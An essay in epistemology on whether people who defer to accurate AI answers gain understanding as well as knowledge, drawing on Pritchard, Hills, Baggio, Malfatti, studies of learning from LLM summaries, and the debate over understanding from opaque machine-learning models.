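# Does deferring to accurate AI give knowledge without understanding, and does it matter?

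## What does understanding add to knowing the right answer, and is it worth more?

Modern epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and related topics, wrote mostly about knowledge until recent decades, when many of them turned to understanding, which seems to be something different. A student can memorise many facts from a textbook and understand very little, but it is hard to picture someone who understands a great deal and knows hardly anything, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out. The difference has a practical side now that people take to AI systems many of the questions they used to take to doctors, teachers and reference books. Someone who asks an AI why a bridge collapsed can get a correct answer, believe it, and still not see how the cause it names could bring down a bridge.

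Philosophers call it testimony when one party tells another something, in speech or writing, and the hearer believes it for that reason. A person defers when she adopts a source's answer because the source gave it, and she merely defers if she does not also examine the reasons herself. Many worries about deferring to AI concern answers that are false, slanted or manipulative. But a user who merely defers to an accurate AI ends up with true beliefs, and probably with knowledge. Is she missing anything, and would it matter if she were?

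### The house fire

Duncan Pritchard's 2010 example has become the standard case of knowledge without understanding. In it, his house burns down, and a fire expert works out from the remains that faulty wiring was the cause. An adult who knows this tells Pritchard's young son, who believes it but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down, because a reliable source told him in words he could follow, but doesn't understand why.

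Suppose the boy asks an accurate AI instead of an adult. The AI has access to the expert's findings and correctly replies, in one sentence, that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy believes it and asks nothing further. As in Pritchard's version, he knows that faulty wiring caused the fire but doesn't understand how.

On the traditional account, knowledge requires a true, justified belief, and many philosophers add that the belief must not be true by luck. Knowing why is knowledge of this kind. On the common analysis, which Lawler sets out in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, a person knows why something happened if she knows that a particular cause brought it about, and the boy meets this condition. Understanding-why, or explanatory understanding, requires a grasp of how the reasons or causes of a fact make it so. Objectual understanding is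 understanding of a whole subject, such as photosynthesis or domestic electricity, and consists in seeing how its parts fit together. A person can have some understanding-why with very little objectual understanding. For example, a householder may see how a hot wire set light to a rafter but be unable to make sense of a fuse box.

"Grasp" is doing a lot of work in these definitions. Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), spells it out as a kind of control over the link between a fact and its reason, and she breaks that control into six abilities. Where *p* is the fact and *q* the reason, a person who understands why *p* can:

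1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, from a slightly different *q* to a slightly different *p*;
5. give *q* as the explanation when she has the information that *p*;
6. give the right explanation in a similar case.

The boy does badly on this list. He has the fifth ability, if only from memory, because he can answer "faulty wiring" when asked why the house burned down. He might manage the first with help. If someone told him that a loose connection heats up as current passes through it until the wood beside it catches fire, he could perhaps follow some of the explanation, but nobody has told him this. His explanation in his own words would only be a paraphrase ("the wires were bad"). Learning of the faulty wiring a day before the fire would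 have given him no particular reason to expect one. He can't handle similar cases either. He doesn't see the danger in an overloaded extension lead under the neighbour's carpet, and if three heaters on one socket blacken a kitchen wall, he either can't explain the damage or repeats "faulty wiring" because that answer was right last time. Hills also has a quicker test, which is to ask what would have happened if, for example, the electricity had been off at the mains or the cables had run through steel pipe. Understanding comes in degrees, as these abilities do.

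Lawler describes the boy's trouble more modestly, with a question borrowed from the philosopher Bradford Skow: "What does that have to do with it?" The boy knows that the fire depended on the wiring, but he lacks information about the facts or principles that connect the two. On this view, someone who understands why has different information from someone who only knows why, but need not have performed any greater intellectual feat.

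### Is understanding only more knowledge?

If the boy lacks an answer to Skow's question, the obvious remedy is to give him one, and then another for each further question. Reductionists about understanding think this is enough, because they hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that someone who knows enough thereby understands. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, traces the view to Aristotle and describes it as dominant in the philosophy of science, where Kareem Khalifa is among its defenders. Khalifa holds that an account of how people know scientific explanations will capture everything of philosophical interest in scientific understanding. In epistemology, Sliwa (2015) argues in *Understanding and Knowing* that knowing is necessary and sufficient for understanding.

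The boy looks like a counterexample to the claim that knowledge is sufficient for understanding. Sliwa agrees that he does not understand, but she thinks this is because he knows too little. He knows one truth about the fire, while the expert knows a great many about insulation, current, heat and timber. *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, which replies to her directly, objects that this appeal to a sufficient amount of knowledge leads to an infinite regress. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Stephen Grimm raise a different difficulty, also using fires. An investigator takes an apprentice round some burnt-out buildings and answers every question the apprentice can think of, down to the physics of radiation and conduction. Eventually the investigator has no more explanations to give and can only ask whether the apprentice doesn't *see* that these factors would produce this result. The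 apprentice believes every word but still cannot interpret a complicated new scene alone. If the two now share all their beliefs, the difference between them must be something other than belief. A reductionist can answer that they do not share them all, because some of what the investigator knows cannot be put into sentences. That seems a fair reply, but it means that "more knowledge" has to include knowledge that cannot be stated, which makes it less ordinary than it first appeared.

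Anti-reductionists also deny that knowledge is necessary for understanding. Hills imagines a class in which every history textbook but one is wildly inaccurate, and a pupil happens to get the accurate one. The pupil reads that Stalin caused the deaths of millions and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but does not know why, because the pupil could so easily have read something false. The same would apply to someone who picked at random from ten AI apps and happened to open the only reliable one. Sliwa replies that "she understands why the drug works but she does not know why it works" sounds like a contradiction. It still sounds like one within longer sentences, where the effect should disappear if it were only a conversational oddity. She adds that luck in finding evidence is common and usually doesn't prevent knowledge. A detective who notices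 the decisive clue only because a spider walked across it still knows who did it. The detective example is persuasive, and the reductionists have the stronger argument on this point.

They do less well if we ask how people talk about the boy. Hills thinks that "you know why but you don't understand why" sounds perfectly natural, and notes that French, German, Russian and several other languages also have separate verbs for knowing and understanding. Hannon calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, is more sceptical. He objects that the claim that the boy doesn't understand why rests on intuition, while the claim that he does know why rests on a theory, the common analysis of knowing why. If we judge both claims by intuition, the contrast fades. Hazlett thinks someone in the boy's position could just as naturally say that he doesn't *really*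 know why the house burned down, since he can't make sense of how wiring could do that, or that he understands why (it was the wiring) but doesn't get how the fire started. He remarks that it would be interesting to test what most people would find natural.

He is probably right that the two English verbs are not enough to establish the distinction. But whatever we call the boy's state, he lacks the fire expert's ability to answer the what-if questions.

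### Why it might be worth more

The question of value goes back at least to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates asks why knowledge is better than true belief, since a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there just as well. Plato answers that knowledge is tied down. A traveller who merely believes this is the right road might turn back when it seems at first to bend the wrong way, while one who knows the way will keep going. Modern philosophers have found the problem hard to solve, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives Linda Zagzebski's illustration of why. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and it is equally unclear what a true belief gains from having come from a reliable process. Anyone who values accurate AI for its reliability faces the same puzzle.

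Jonathan Kvanvig concluded in 2003 that epistemologists should have been defending the value of understanding rather than knowledge. He allowed that they could explain why knowledge is better than a belief that merely happens to be true, but not why it is better than justified true belief that falls just short of knowledge. Suppose a woman reads the correct time off a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but by most accounts she does not know the time. Philosophers rule out such cases, named after Edmund Gettier, by adding a clause against luck to the definition of knowledge, and Kvanvig saw nothing valuable in what the clause adds. He thought the value of understanding was easier to defend, and called understanding "a milestone to be achieved by long and sustained efforts". It requires a person to grasp how her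 beliefs fit together, it comes in degrees, and it can survive the kind of luck that prevents knowledge.

Berit Brogaard objected that his comparison was unfair. Knowledge of a whole subject also requires coherent beliefs, and understanding *that* something is so requires no more coherence than knowing that it is. She argued that understanding has no advantage when it is compared with the same kind of knowledge. Her objection seems sound against the general claim that understanding is worth more than knowledge. It doesn't help the boy, though, because he knows only one fact about electrical fires and has neither knowledge nor understanding of the subject as a whole.

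Pritchard's argument is more direct. It runs roughly as follows.

1. An achievement is a success that comes about because of the person's ability. An archer who hits the target through skill achieves something; one whose stray arrow a gust of wind blows back on course does not.
2. Achievements have final value, meaning that they are worth having for their own sake and not only for what they lead to.
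3. To count as an achievement in the sense that matters, the success must also involve overcoming a significant obstacle or exercising a significant level of ability.
4. Understanding why something happened is always an achievement of this kind, because one must have a sound story about how cause and effect connect and must put it together by one's own powers.
5. Knowledge that comes from testimony often is not. A visitor to Chicago who asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower, in an example of Jennifer Lackey's, comes away with knowledge, but the credit for her being right belongs mostly to the passer-by.
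6. So understanding has a final value that knowledge often lacks.

In the AI version of the house fire, most of the credit for the boy's true belief belongs to the expert who examined the scene and the people who built a system that reports such findings correctly. The boy deserves a little credit for asking, and for choosing a good source if he did choose it. On Pritchard's view, he has a true and useful belief but has achieved almost nothing.

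A minor objection to the second step is that some achievements are trivial and others wicked. Defenders reply that an achievement can be good as an achievement but bad or worthless overall. The fourth step faces a more serious objection. Hazlett describes coming home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog nibbling on a scrap of it. One understands at once why the pillow is in pieces, without overcoming any obstacle or making any real effort. Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, also argues that coming to understand something need not be an achievement, and concludes that Pritchard's explanation of its value fails.

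Pritchard counts an easy success as an achievement if the ease comes from great skill, as when Sherlock Holmes reads a room at a glance. But seeing what the dog did to the pillow takes only ordinary experience with dogs. If that is enough skill for an achievement, it is hard to deny that learning from testimony can be one too. Hazlett points out that a hearer must have the concepts to follow what she is told, work out what the speaker means, and judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere, and that any of these can be hard. A lay patient who correctly follows her oncologist's account of her tumour has done more than someone who sees what the dog did.

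So understanding is often, but not always, an achievement, and testimonial knowledge sometimes is too. They differ only in how often they are achievements. The pillow example also concerns understanding why a single event occurred. Easy cases of objectual understanding, or understanding a whole subject, are much harder to think of, since nobody understands organic chemistry at a glance. Kvanvig's remark about long and sustained efforts fits this kind of understanding far better than it fits the pillow example.

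### If only true belief matters

Veritists hold that true belief is the only basic epistemic good. On their view, anything else has epistemic value because it leads to true beliefs or consists partly of them. The apprentice poses a problem for this view because if she and the investigator share all their beliefs, and the investigator is still better off, then something besides true belief must count.

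The philosopher Xingming Hu denies that the investigator and the apprentice share all their beliefs. To know that the wiring caused the fire, he argues, a person must be able to rule out at least a few alternatives, such as that the colour of the wire caused it or that the owner caused it by washing his hands. Anyone who can do that can answer a few what-if questions, and so already has at least a rudimentary grasp of why the fire started. The boy therefore either understands a little more than Pritchard allowed or does not fully believe the sentence he repeats. Hu adds that a person with a fuller understanding also believes that what she grasps is accurate. The investigator fully believes this about her detailed picture of how fires spread, but the apprentice cannot, because she does not have that picture. Hu compares her to Daniel Dennett's example of a small child who says "Daddy is a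 doctor" with only a dim idea of what a doctor is. Veritists can therefore explain why the investigator is better off by pointing to a true belief that she holds fully and the apprentice at best half-holds, and they can add that some truths matter more than others.

Hu also gives an example against the view that achievement adds epistemic value. Peter, aged six, works out with some trouble that 207 + 86 = 293. A mathematician who could do the sum instantly doesn't bother and takes Peter's word for it. Only Peter has achieved something, yet it would be strange to say that he is doing better epistemically with regard to that sum. Hu grants that the achievement is worth something to Peter, but classes it with intellectual pleasure, which makes a life go better without being a goal of inquiry.

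The sum is a good example against Pritchard, but it does not apply to the boy's case, because the mathematician who defers already sees why the answer is right. Hu's account of the apprentice is also open to an objection. A person can fully hold the extra true belief only if she has the grasp, so an opponent can say that the grasp makes her better off and the belief merely comes with it. Hu replies that a mirror also represents the world accurately, yet nobody thinks it is doing well as an inquirer, because it takes no view on whether its images are right. This shows that accurate representation is not enough without belief, but not that belief alone makes a person better off when she has both.

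Suppose the veritist is right, and understanding has no basic epistemic value beyond the true beliefs it contains and the further ones it leads to. The boy is still worse off than the expert, because he has fewer true beliefs about the fire and only partly grasps some of them. But more true beliefs could in principle repair that loss, and an accurate AI can supply many. Any other value in working things out for oneself would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from what makes a life one's own. Understanding is also less useful as a route to new truths if the boy can always ask the AI again. He has to think of asking, though, and if he does not see how a wire could start a fire, he has no reason to ask about the extension lead still under the neighbour's carpet.

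## Can an accurate AI answer give its user understanding?

Suppose the boy does ask the AI how a wire could start a fire, and it tells him about loose connections and hot timber. He now has an explanation as well as the bare answer, "faulty wiring". He may take the explanation on trust and be able to repeat it, or he may work it through until he sees what else follows from it, such as the danger in the neighbour's extension lead. The bare answer gave him no understanding, but working through the explanation gives him some. Philosophers disagree about whether telling someone an explanation can be enough to give them understanding.

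### Learning from a source that may know nothing

Plausibly, a speaker can pass on only the knowledge she has, and an AI may have none because it may have no beliefs. Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* examines this idea. Closure principles describe how knowledge carries forward from the premises of an inference to its conclusion, while counter-closure principles go from the knowledge someone ends up with back to its source. The counter-closure principle for testimony is that if a hearer knows something, and believes it solely because a speaker told her, then the speaker knows it too. Baggio formulates a parallel principle for understanding. If both principles are true, and AI systems neither know nor understand anything, then nobody can get knowledge or understanding from an AI's word alone.

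Baggio argues that counter-closure already fails for inference. A man reads 2:58 on his expensive watch and concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. The time is really 2:57, so he has reasoned from a falsehood, but he surely knows that he isn't late. He could fall back on the true belief that it is about 2:58. Another man wrongly believes that his classmate Nogot owns a Ford and infers that somebody in the class owns one. He is right, but only because a different classmate, Havit, owns one. He has no such true belief to fall back on, and he doesn't know that somebody in the class owns a Ford.

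For testimony, Baggio borrows a character from Malfatti's *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019). Lilith is a high school science teacher who privately denies that human activity is warming the planet. When the principal asks her to give a seminar on climate change, she reads the right sources and explains accurately how greenhouse gases raise temperatures, because she thinks she has a duty to present what most scientists believe. Her students believe her and seem to learn why the planet is warming, although Lilith cannot know this herself because she doesn't believe it.

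Baggio's argument uses an imaginary diagnostic system, HealthBot-X, that has no beliefs. A patient, Tom, has had muscle weakness, pain and bouts of paralysis for over five years, and no specialist can explain them. HealthBot-X suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors form their beliefs based on its output and then confirm the diagnosis.

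One objection is that Lilith only passes on what her students are really learning from the textbooks. Baggio answers that students would still learn from the textbooks if their author were also a climate change denier. A weaker principle would require only that the original source have the knowledge. The boy's AI would satisfy it, because a fire expert had examined the house. HealthBot-X would not, because nobody had made Tom's diagnosis before. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system, would also fail, because it predicted protein structures that biologists had long been unable to determine.

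Critics may also deny that an AI testifies, since it has no intentions and we can't hold it responsible as we would a person. Baggio replies that we can judge how well a heart pumps without blaming it for anything, and can judge an AI's output by similar standards. This reply may be unnecessary, because if an AI doesn't testify, a principle about testimony doesn't apply to it, and its user is more like someone reading a thermometer. She can get knowledge from the AI whether or not it testifies.

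The argument is less convincing for understanding. The output makes sense to Tom's doctors largely because of their years of medical training. Tom's partner, who typed in the symptoms, could have read the same screen and learned the name of the disease but very little about why it paralyses people. Baggio gives good reason to think that people can come to understand something from a source that doesn't understand it, but they may have to do more than believe what they are told.

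Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, treats these two points separately. She thinks that, for objectual understanding, the claim that a speaker must understand her subject and the matching claim about knowledge are either both true or both false. But she finds it obviously false that a hearer who believes everything an expert says about a subject will thereby understand it. As an undergraduate, she listened carefully to lectures on Donald Davidson's theory of the mind and trusted the lecturer completely, but didn't understand the theory until she went home and drew diagrams.

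### Can abilities be told?

Gordon is a pessimist about testimony, meaning she thinks telling someone something cannot pass on understanding in the way it can pass on knowledge. Optimists think it can. Linda Zagzebski, another pessimist, allows that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, in the hope that the student will acquire it. Alison Hills also holds that understanding why something is so cannot have the same relationship to testimony as knowing why.

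Their strongest argument starts from the abilities on Hills's list, such as drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. If understanding consists of abilities, and telling people things can't give them abilities, then it can't give them understanding either. A violin teacher, for example, can describe bowing perfectly to a pupil who still can't play. Zagzebski likens understanding to mastery of an art or skill, and Hills says that the control understanding involves comes from practice.

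Hazlett replies that the abilities to explain climate change and to predict what a new policy would do to it are consequences of understanding it rather than parts of that understanding. Knowledge also brings abilities, since a person who knows something can infer whatever obviously follows from it. Speakers don't give her that ability, but they can still give her knowledge. Hazlett also doubts that every ability takes practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches cooks to touch thumb and index finger lightly together and press the muscle below the thumb, which feels like rare meat. With the middle finger added, it feels like medium-rare meat. A cook who has heard this can test a steak correctly on the first attempt.

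Hazlett seems right that understanding explains the abilities, but then a hearer who lacks the abilities probably lacks understanding too. Gordon lacked understanding after her lectures, even though she believed what she had heard. The reply helps the optimist by defeating an argument that telling *cannot* produce understanding, but it doesn't explain why telling so often fails to.

Hazlett's other reply explains this better. People often explain things to each other, which pessimists tend to overlook when they picture testimony as one person asserting a sentence and another believing it. Explaining involves more than asserting a series of truths, and often uses comparisons and analogies. Alfred Hitchcock is said to have explained suspense by contrasting a bomb under a table that goes off, which is merely a surprise, with one that doesn't. Explaining can also be a conversation in which the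 hearer asks questions or has to answer them. A father who wants someone to understand his daughter may refuse to call her an introvert or an extrovert, and instead say that she steals the show at dinner parties but finds them exhausting, so that the listener has to put the two facts together.

Zagzebski could agree with nearly all of this and say that the father has recreated the conditions for understanding. Hazlett admits that a pessimist can define testimony to exclude explaining, though he thinks nothing is gained by it. To that extent, the two sides are arguing about what "testimony" means. They agree that a person can come away from a conversation understanding something. An AI can hold a conversation, but a user who wants only the answer can skip the explanation.

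In *Testifying Understanding* (2017), Kenneth Boyd makes the optimist's case with an example from baseball. A pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls, which gives the batter a free trip to first base. A spectator who knows a little about the game asks why. Her friend says that this batter is very good and the next one is poor, so it is safer not to let this one hit. Boyd thinks that a person can get understanding directly by being told if it is easy for anyone, or easy for her because of what she already knows. He suggests that pessimists find their view plausible because they choose examples that are hard for the hearer.

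Boyd assumes for the sake of argument that a speaker must have what she passes on, a condition an AI might not meet. But if hearers can gain knowledge from the words themselves, whatever the speaker's state of mind, he sees no reason why they couldn't gain understanding the same way.

His account fits the earlier cases well. The baseball explanation would mean nothing to someone who had never heard of first base, just as "faulty wiring" meant little to the boy. An electrician who read the same two words might understand at once why the house burned down. The same accurate answer can therefore give one user understanding and another only knowledge, depending on what each already knows.

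### Fitting the explanation to the learner

In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) asks what an AI would have to do about this difference between learners. She imagines a future "ChatGPT 95", which works like the ChatGPT of her time but draws only on the best available information and admits when it has no answer. She has no doubt that its users could get knowledge from it. If understanding were just knowing an explanation, as some reductionists hold, the answer to whether they could also get understanding from it would be "trivially yes". Baggio objects that this standard is too low, since a program would count as a source of understanding for everyone who believed its explanations, even if hardly anyone could follow them.

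Malfatti assumes instead that how well a person understands something depends on how it fits with the rest of what she thinks. A teacher therefore needs what Malfatti calls epistemic empathy, the ability to see how things look from the learner's position. In her example, a pupil on a school trip to Lake Constance notices some flamingos and guesses that they have escaped from a zoo. The teacher replies that there is no zoo nearby and that climate change is the most likely explanation. She points out that it is mid-November and they are in shirtsleeves, and reminds the pupil of the green parrots they saw in the schoolyard the week before. She has worked out that the pupil thinks the lake is too cold for flamingos, and uses things the pupil has already noticed to correct that belief.

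When Malfatti told ChatGPT 4 that she had seen flamingos at the lake, and added "Weird, right?", it offered three explanations. The birds might have strayed during migration, escaped from captivity, or been released on purpose. She was impressed that it recognised a request for an explanation when she hadn't asked for one directly. It also wrote a version for a four-year-old, in which flamingos are like travellers who perhaps wanted to see the beautiful lake. That version suits a small child's vocabulary but explains almost nothing. Malfatti notes that the system was writing for average users of different types, not for individuals, and thinks that one with enough information about each user would probably do much better. Her dialogues are only illustrations from a model that newer ones have since overtaken, and she didn't test whether any reader understood more afterwards.

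A more accurate explanation can suit a learner less well. Malfatti imagines a five-year-old who believes that a ball falls because of the force of gravity. A parent could correct her by saying that it falls because spacetime is curved, which is closer to the truth but useless to her. An AI built to give the most accurate answer might make the same mistake.

Malfatti also thinks that good teachers care about their pupils' intellectual well-being, and that ChatGPT can act as if it cared but never will. Part of her reason is that a caring teacher is more dependable, because she wouldn't start teaching falsehoods if someone paid her to. That matters little here, since we are assuming the AI is accurate. A more troubling example of hers is a pupil who wants only to be the star of the pub trivia night and learns isolated facts by heart. A caring teacher would try to interest him in something better,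 or set an exam that he couldn't pass without understanding the subject. An AI that gave him what he asked for would supply more facts. Better explanations wouldn't solve his problem, because the obstacle is what he wants from the AI.

### What happened when people learned from AI

Do people work through good explanations when they have access to them? Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. They predicted that people who read an AI's summary would learn less deeply than people who followed web links, because a summary spares its readers the work of finding and combining information. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one experiment in which 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting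 a vegetable garden, read about the subject using either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the advice.

A difference between those two groups might only mean that Google and ChatGPT supplied different facts. A second experiment, with 1,979 people, therefore gave everyone the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, so accuracy was the same for both groups. A third, on how to live more healthily, compared ordinary Google search with Google's AI summaries. Across the experiments, people who read summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also wrote shorter advice, which varied less from person to person. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from rated the summary readers' advice as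 less helpful and less informative, and were less willing to follow it.

These results concern the difference between taking an explanation on trust and working it through. The web readers also relied on what others told them, but they had to choose what to read and combine it themselves. Adding links to the summaries didn't make up for skipping that work. Melumad writes in ScienceAlert that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to look further into the sources.

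The experiments didn't measure recall, though, or understanding in the sense of Hills's abilities. For example, nobody asked the participants what would happen to the tomatoes if the bed were in shade all day. Someone may write short, unoriginal advice because they understand little, or because they can't be bothered to write more. The participants were paid volunteers whose pay didn't depend on how good their advice was, and many were advising an imaginary friend. The experiments give fairly strong evidence that summaries reduce effort, and weaker evidence that they reduce understanding.

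People's own reports of how they learn can also mislead. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than before but scored lower than a control group that studied by traditional methods. The test used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which can reward recall as much as understanding. The comparison also doesn't hold the accuracy of the material constant.

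Other tests of knowledge favour AI. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools randomised trials of students in fields such as medicine and nursing. In 12 studies with 955 participants, personalised learning aids built on language models raised theoretical knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). The results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large loss (−0.81) to a very large gain (1.88), and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The pooled score doesn't separate students who understood the material from those who memorised it, or hold accuracy constant across the trials. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 also found moderate to large gains in achievement and moderate gains in higher-order reasoning,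 but treats these findings as provisional.

How students use the AI may explain some of the disagreement. A student who lets the AI do the work has little reason to think the material through, while one who answers its questions must do some of the reasoning herself.

Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, tested an AI assistant that held back its conclusions. The study divided 270 secondary-school pupils (average age 14.6) into three groups of 90, which all used the same core content and data to study how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the problem with the assistant, which asked questions, pressed for evidence and raised objections, but would not make the decision. Another did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and the third had ordinary lessons.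 Markers scored each pupil's reasoning before and after the study on seven steps, from defining the problem to monitoring the results of a decision.

All three groups improved, and the AI group improved most. Its advantage was large over ordinary lessons and moderate to large over the investigation without AI. These scores come closer to measuring understanding than a test of facts, because pupils had to reason about a problem with no single right answer. However, the AI coached pupils in some of the steps that the markers scored, such as considering the people affected and comparing options. Gousopoulos also assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils to each group, so differences between classes or teachers may account for part of the result.

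The study didn't hold accuracy constant either, since the AI could make mistakes. Pupils learned beforehand how to check its claims against the sources provided, and those who checked more often gained more. If the AI had always been right, the checks would have caught no errors, but pupils would still have had to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, which is one way to work through an explanation. However, the more diligent pupils may have both checked more and learned more, and the checking itself may have made little difference.

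## Can scientists understand the world through a model they cannot see into?

An AI that explains its answer at least gives the user something to work through, but many of the AI models that scientists use offer no explanation. For example, a model may use a patient's medical records to estimate the probability that she will develop schizophrenia, while its engineers can't say how it reached that estimate. Philosophers use the term "opacity" for the degree to which people can't tell how a model gets from input to output. Opacity may seem to prevent anyone from using such a model to learn why people develop schizophrenia, however accurate it is.

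Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model's opacity does not by itself prevent understanding. She says that some opaque models give scientists little understanding, but in her view the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain.

Sullivan's argument depends on a distinction between understanding a model and using it to understand a phenomenon. A programmer may know every line of a weather simulation without knowing whether real storms behave like the simulated ones. Sullivan asks how much people need to know about how a model works before they can use it to understand something else.

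### Coins on a checkerboard

Her main example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know why so many populations are segregated. He placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. The coins represent people who want at least 30% of their neighbours to be of their own type. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays put if three of them match it, but moves to the nearest empty square if only two do. The moves continue until every coin has enough matching neighbours. By then the board is segregated, even though the people represented would all have accepted being in the minority.

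If the coins stand for people of different races and the empty squares for vacant houses, the model shows that segregation *could* arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation gives the reason real cities are segregated, which requires evidence that such preferences drive people's moves. Nobody had that evidence when Schelling introduced the model. Studies in the early 1990s supplied some, though Sullivan describes it as limited. If those studies had shown that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would not have explained segregation in any actual city, even though anyone can see exactly how the model works.

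People can also learn from Schelling's model without knowing all its details. It makes no difference whether the coins sit on a checkerboard or a Go board, or which coin moves first. Similarly, a climate scientist whose program calculates factorials (7 × 6 × 5 and so on down to 1) doesn't need to know which of several methods it uses. Sullivan calls such hidden details implementation black boxes. But she accepts that Schelling's model could hardly explain anything if people knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, because they wouldn't know the rule about neighbours.

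Sullivan therefore has to show that modern AI models aren't opaque to that degree. Her examples are deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the weights in those calculations, and there may be hundreds of millions of weights. Engineers can't predict the final weights or say what most of them mean, but they choose the data, the layers and the training method, and they test the finished network on new cases. For image classifiers, they can also make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result. Such a map might show that a network for telling dogs from wolves was responding to snow in the background. Sullivan thinks this high-level knowledge is enough to make understanding possible.

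### Three networks

To show that the link matters, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. Researchers published them between 2016 and 2018, so their scores don't reflect what current systems can do.

One model classified photographs of skin as melanoma or healthy moles, and its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. They had trained it mainly on white skin, and it was unreliable on other skin tones. Within that limit, Sullivan thinks the link between the model and the disease is strong, because doctors already knew a great deal about how melanoma looks, and appearance is their main reason for investigating a mole. The model can therefore help a doctor understand, and explain to a patient, why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

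Deep Patient, built at Mount Sinai, learned from the records of more than 700,000 patients. Its makers tested it on 76,214 of them, using records up to 2013 to predict which of 78 conditions doctors would diagnose in 2014, and reported a 15% improvement in predictive accuracy. The evidence linking the network's patterns to disease is only partial. Medical knowledge guided the choice of data and conditions, but nobody knew why many of the patterns held. The network was also surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its makers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, a record of the test did little to predict the disease. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only the development of disease. She thinks it shows how prediction from records is possible and suggests hypotheses for clinical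 trials or long-term studies, but doesn't yet explain why people fall ill.

The third network, by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, predicted sexual orientation from photographs of white Americans on dating websites. Given five images each of a gay and a straight person, it identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. This is easier than identifying gay people in a crowd, where most faces belong to straight people. Wang and Kosinski took the result as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both orientation and facial features. But they acknowledged that the network used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan adds that other scientific evidence counts against the theory. The link is therefore very weak, and the network's accuracy does not help explain why people are gay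 or straight.

Like an experiment, the comparison holds opacity constant across the networks while the link varies, and understanding varies with the link. But does that show that opacity is harmless?

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, agree with Sullivan that a model must have a suitable link to the phenomenon, but reject her further claim that scientists don't need to understand the models better than they do now. They point out that the comparison supports only the first claim. Similarly, a gardener who keeps three bean plants in the same dim room and waters them differently will discover that water matters, but will learn nothing about light.

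Sullivan also judges the networks on questions of different difficulty. She credits the melanoma network with helping to explain why a doctor should remove a mole, but judges the other two on whether they help explain why people develop a disease or an orientation. The melanoma network would probably do no better than Deep Patient if it were judged on whether it helps explain why some moles become cancerous. Some of the difference she attributes to the link may therefore come from the questions.

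### Right for the wrong reasons

Sullivan's argument that opacity is harmless therefore depends on the factorial and checkerboard examples. Räz and Beisbart think that neural networks are too different from both. A programmer knows what the hidden factorial calculation is supposed to produce because a short rule defines the factorial of every number, but no such rule defines which images show a handwritten 7. There are about 10²³⁶ possible images of just 28 by 28 black or white pixels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. Schelling also chose the rule for his coins himself, whereas a network acquires its rules in training. Saliency maps each describe the network's behaviour only around a single image, and Räz and Beisbart cite tests in which some widely used methods produced similar maps even after researchers had scrambled the network.

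Räz and Beisbart also ask what kind of understanding Sullivan has in mind. Deep Patient may show that a single model can predict many diseases, but this does not identify a possible cause of any of them. It may suggest where to look for causes, but a lucky guess could do that too. Räz and Beisbart allow that networks can improve objectual understanding by revealing how things in a field are correlated. They deny that this amounts to much understanding-why, which requires something close to the actual explanation.

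To get that close, they argue, scientists need to know why a network succeeds. In 2022 there was no complete theory of why deep networks do well on new data. In one experiment, researchers shuffled the labels on training images at random, so that there was nothing general to learn. Networks still learned to reproduce the random labels, so they must have memorised the images. Yet when the labels were correct, networks learned general patterns, even though they had the capacity to memorise. If nobody knows what a network is relying on, it may be making good predictions for reasons that have little to do with the causes of what it predicts.

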